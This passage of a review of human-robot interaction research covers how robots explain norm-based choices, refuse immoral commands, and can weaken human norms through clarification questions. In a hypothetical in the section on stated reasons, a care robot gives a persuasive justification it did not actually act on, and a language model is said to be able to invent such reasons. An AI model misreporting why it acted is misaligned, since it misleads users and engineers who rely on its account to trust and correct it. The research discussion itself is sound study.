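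Kasenberg and colleagues tested the dialogues on 89 people, each of whom read one of three versions. In the first, the program gave its full answers. In the second, it gave only brief ones, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules. In the third, the answers had the same content as the full ones, but the rules were worded in a stilted, half-translated way.

The version of the answer people received accounted for 25% of the variation in how well they said they understood the robot's message, 28% in their reported understanding of how it made decisions, and 12% in their trust that it would obey norms in a principled way. The full answers scored higher than both alternatives on the two measures of understanding. On trust, they scored clearly higher than the stilted version (p = .004) but not the brief one (p = .060), although the paper concludes that they did better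 than both. Both alternatives were weak comparisons, and no participant interacted with a real robot.

People can also dispute a norm once the agent has stated it. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes an extension that lets users add or remove norms by speaking to the agent, or ask what it would do if its norms were different. A nurse could use this to correct a bad rule, but the hospital would have to control who can make changes. Otherwise, the patient could delete the rule about reporting danger before mentioning her tablets.

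### When the stated reason is not the real one

The shopping program assumes that the robot found the best possible plan, so it never checks whether the alternative might have been better. A robot that had made a planning error should admit it and apologise, but this program cannot. It also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a reasonable choice that turned out badly by chance.

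It is worse when a robot gives a good reason that it didn't act on. Suppose the care robot follows a crude rule to report every remark about medicines, but tells the patient that it told the nurse because the patient's life was in danger. Protecting her life does justify telling the nurse, but the robot was only following its rule. The patient will reasonably conclude that harmless secrets are safe with it. When she later confides that she throws away her vitamins, it will report that too. An engineer who believed the stated reason would also check the wrong rule for the fault.

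This is less likely with a program like the one for shopping, because it takes its justifications from the same rules and costs that produced the plan. A robot that used a language model to write its justifications could produce a persuasive one for almost anything it did. Testers could check such a robot by changing the fact it cites. If it says it acted to prevent danger, they can repeat the conversation with vitamins instead of heart tablets and see whether it still tells the nurse.

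A reason can also fail because it doesn't suit a machine. When someone makes a suspiciously generous offer without explaining it well, people sometimes imagine "phantom costs", meaning bad intentions or hidden risks. In earlier studies of this effect, a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, and said that it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch considered this implausible for a robot. They repeated the experiment in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* and found that plausible explanations made people less suspicious. The care robot should therefore not say that it couldn't bear to watch the patient suffer. That would be hard to believe, and it would also be superficial state deception, like the robot's complaint about the couch.

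### Refusing a command

Sometimes the robot can address a violation before it happens. Suppose the patient had told it to hide the tablets for her. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots must be able to reject commands that might violate norms and harm people, and that the wording of a refusal matters.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) suggested three possible replies to an immoral command and planned to test them. In the case of the tablets, the robot could ask a pointed question ("Do you really want me to hide your medicine?"), refuse ("I can't hide a patient's medicine") or rebuke the person ("You shouldn't ask me to do that").

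Asking a question seems best when the robot may not know a relevant fact, for instance that a doctor has stopped the prescription. Refusing is better when no likely fact would make the act acceptable. If the norm is minor, the robot could object and then comply, as when a nurse with her hands full tells it to leave a trolley in the corridor for a moment.

Wen and Williams (2022) warn in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* that a response that is too harsh or too mild for the violation may work less well and damage people's rapport with the robot. A rebuke might suit a visitor who tells the robot to take another patient's painkillers, but be too harsh for one who asks it to fetch a chair from a closed ward.

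Refusing can itself create a norm conflict. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, cite research in which robots that broke politeness norms seemed less likeable or too harsh, even when they did so to enforce a moral norm.

The reason the robot gives for refusing also matters. If it says only that it can't reach the drawer, it implies that it would hide the tablets if it could. The reason should also be neither too narrow nor too broad. "I can't hide this tablet" doesn't rule out hiding the others, and "I can't do harm" doesn't tell the patient what the robot objects to.

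### How a question can weaken a norm

A robot may influence people's norms without breaking a norm or refusing a command. Robots that can ask for clarification typically do so as soon as they find a command ambiguous, before they check whether it is acceptable. Suppose there are two patients in a room, a visitor tells such a robot to read out the patient's notes, and the robot asks which patient. People normally ask only for information they need, so the question implies that the robot would read out at least one patient's notes. If the visitor picks a patient and the robot then refuses, it still hasn't ruled out reading the other patient's notes.

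*A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) tested the effect of such questions on 47 Americans. Participants imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one. Their average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83. Their average rating of how permissible the robot itself would consider the act also rose, from 3.13 to 4.62. The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice could have been enough to change the ratings.

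The 2019 experiment by Jackson and Williams added a control group and replaced the written story with videos of a real robot, a small humanoid called Pepper. In one video, a person told Pepper to knock over the computer, and in the other, to inspect it. In both videos, Pepper asked which computer the person meant. The 58 participants in the analysis rated, before and after watching, how permissible it would be to knock over a computer.

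The ratings rose more among the 29 people who had seen the command to knock it over. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is large, but the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. Jackson and Williams calculated that the result strongly supported the finding of an earlier text-based study, although they had changed too much for it to count as a direct replication. The same laboratory ran these studies with small online samples, so an independent replication would be valuable.

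The control group also leaves open whether the robot's question caused the change, because the two groups heard different commands too. When someone who works in a laboratory tells a robot to knock over a computer, viewers may infer that the computer is broken or worthless. Jackson and Williams concede that the command could have caused the change. Researchers could separate the effects of the command and the question by showing a third group the same command with no reply from the robot.

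In 2020, Jackson and Williams published a remedy. The robot first lists every possible meaning of the command and simulates each one in a copy of its model of the world. It sets aside any that are forbidden or impossible and records why. What it does next depends on how many remain:

- If none remain, it says why it cannot carry out any of them.
- If one remains, it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and starts.
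- If several remain, it asks the person to choose among those only.

The robot in the two-patient room would therefore refuse to read out either patient's notes. If one of the patients had agreed to share his notes with the visitor, the robot would say it assumed she meant his, then read them out. This gives the visitor the benefit of the doubt at little risk, because the robot has already checked that it is allowed to read those notes to her.

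An experiment with human participants indicated that the method reduced both the false impression of the robot and the weakening of the norm. This suggests that the robot's reply matters, but it doesn't prove that the question caused these problems, since a firm refusal might also undo the effect of a bad command.

The method rejects any plan that involves something forbidden, so when every option breaks a norm, it would reject them all and list the reasons. Because it is not designed for norm conflicts, a designer would have to combine it with a way to rank or weigh the violations.

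Nobody knows yet how long a robot's influence on norms lasts. In these studies, people answered within minutes, and no one measured what they did afterwards. A visitor who comes to think it more acceptable to read a stranger's notes may have forgotten the idea by the time she leaves.

Robots can also influence norms openly, by giving advice. Starr and colleagues had people judge a human or robot assistant who advised the repairman in the runaway-train story. People trusted either assistant more when it recommended diverting the train. They blamed the robot more than the human overall, but the evidence for a difference was strong only when the advice was to do nothing. In that case, the robot's blame rating was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human's was 3.4. These figures exclude the 39% of people in the robot groups who refused to treat a robot as a target of blame.

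A robot's influence could also spread further than a person's. A nurse who phrases a question carelessly affects the few people who hear her, but a dialogue program that a manufacturer installs in a thousand hospitals will repeat the same mistake in all of them.
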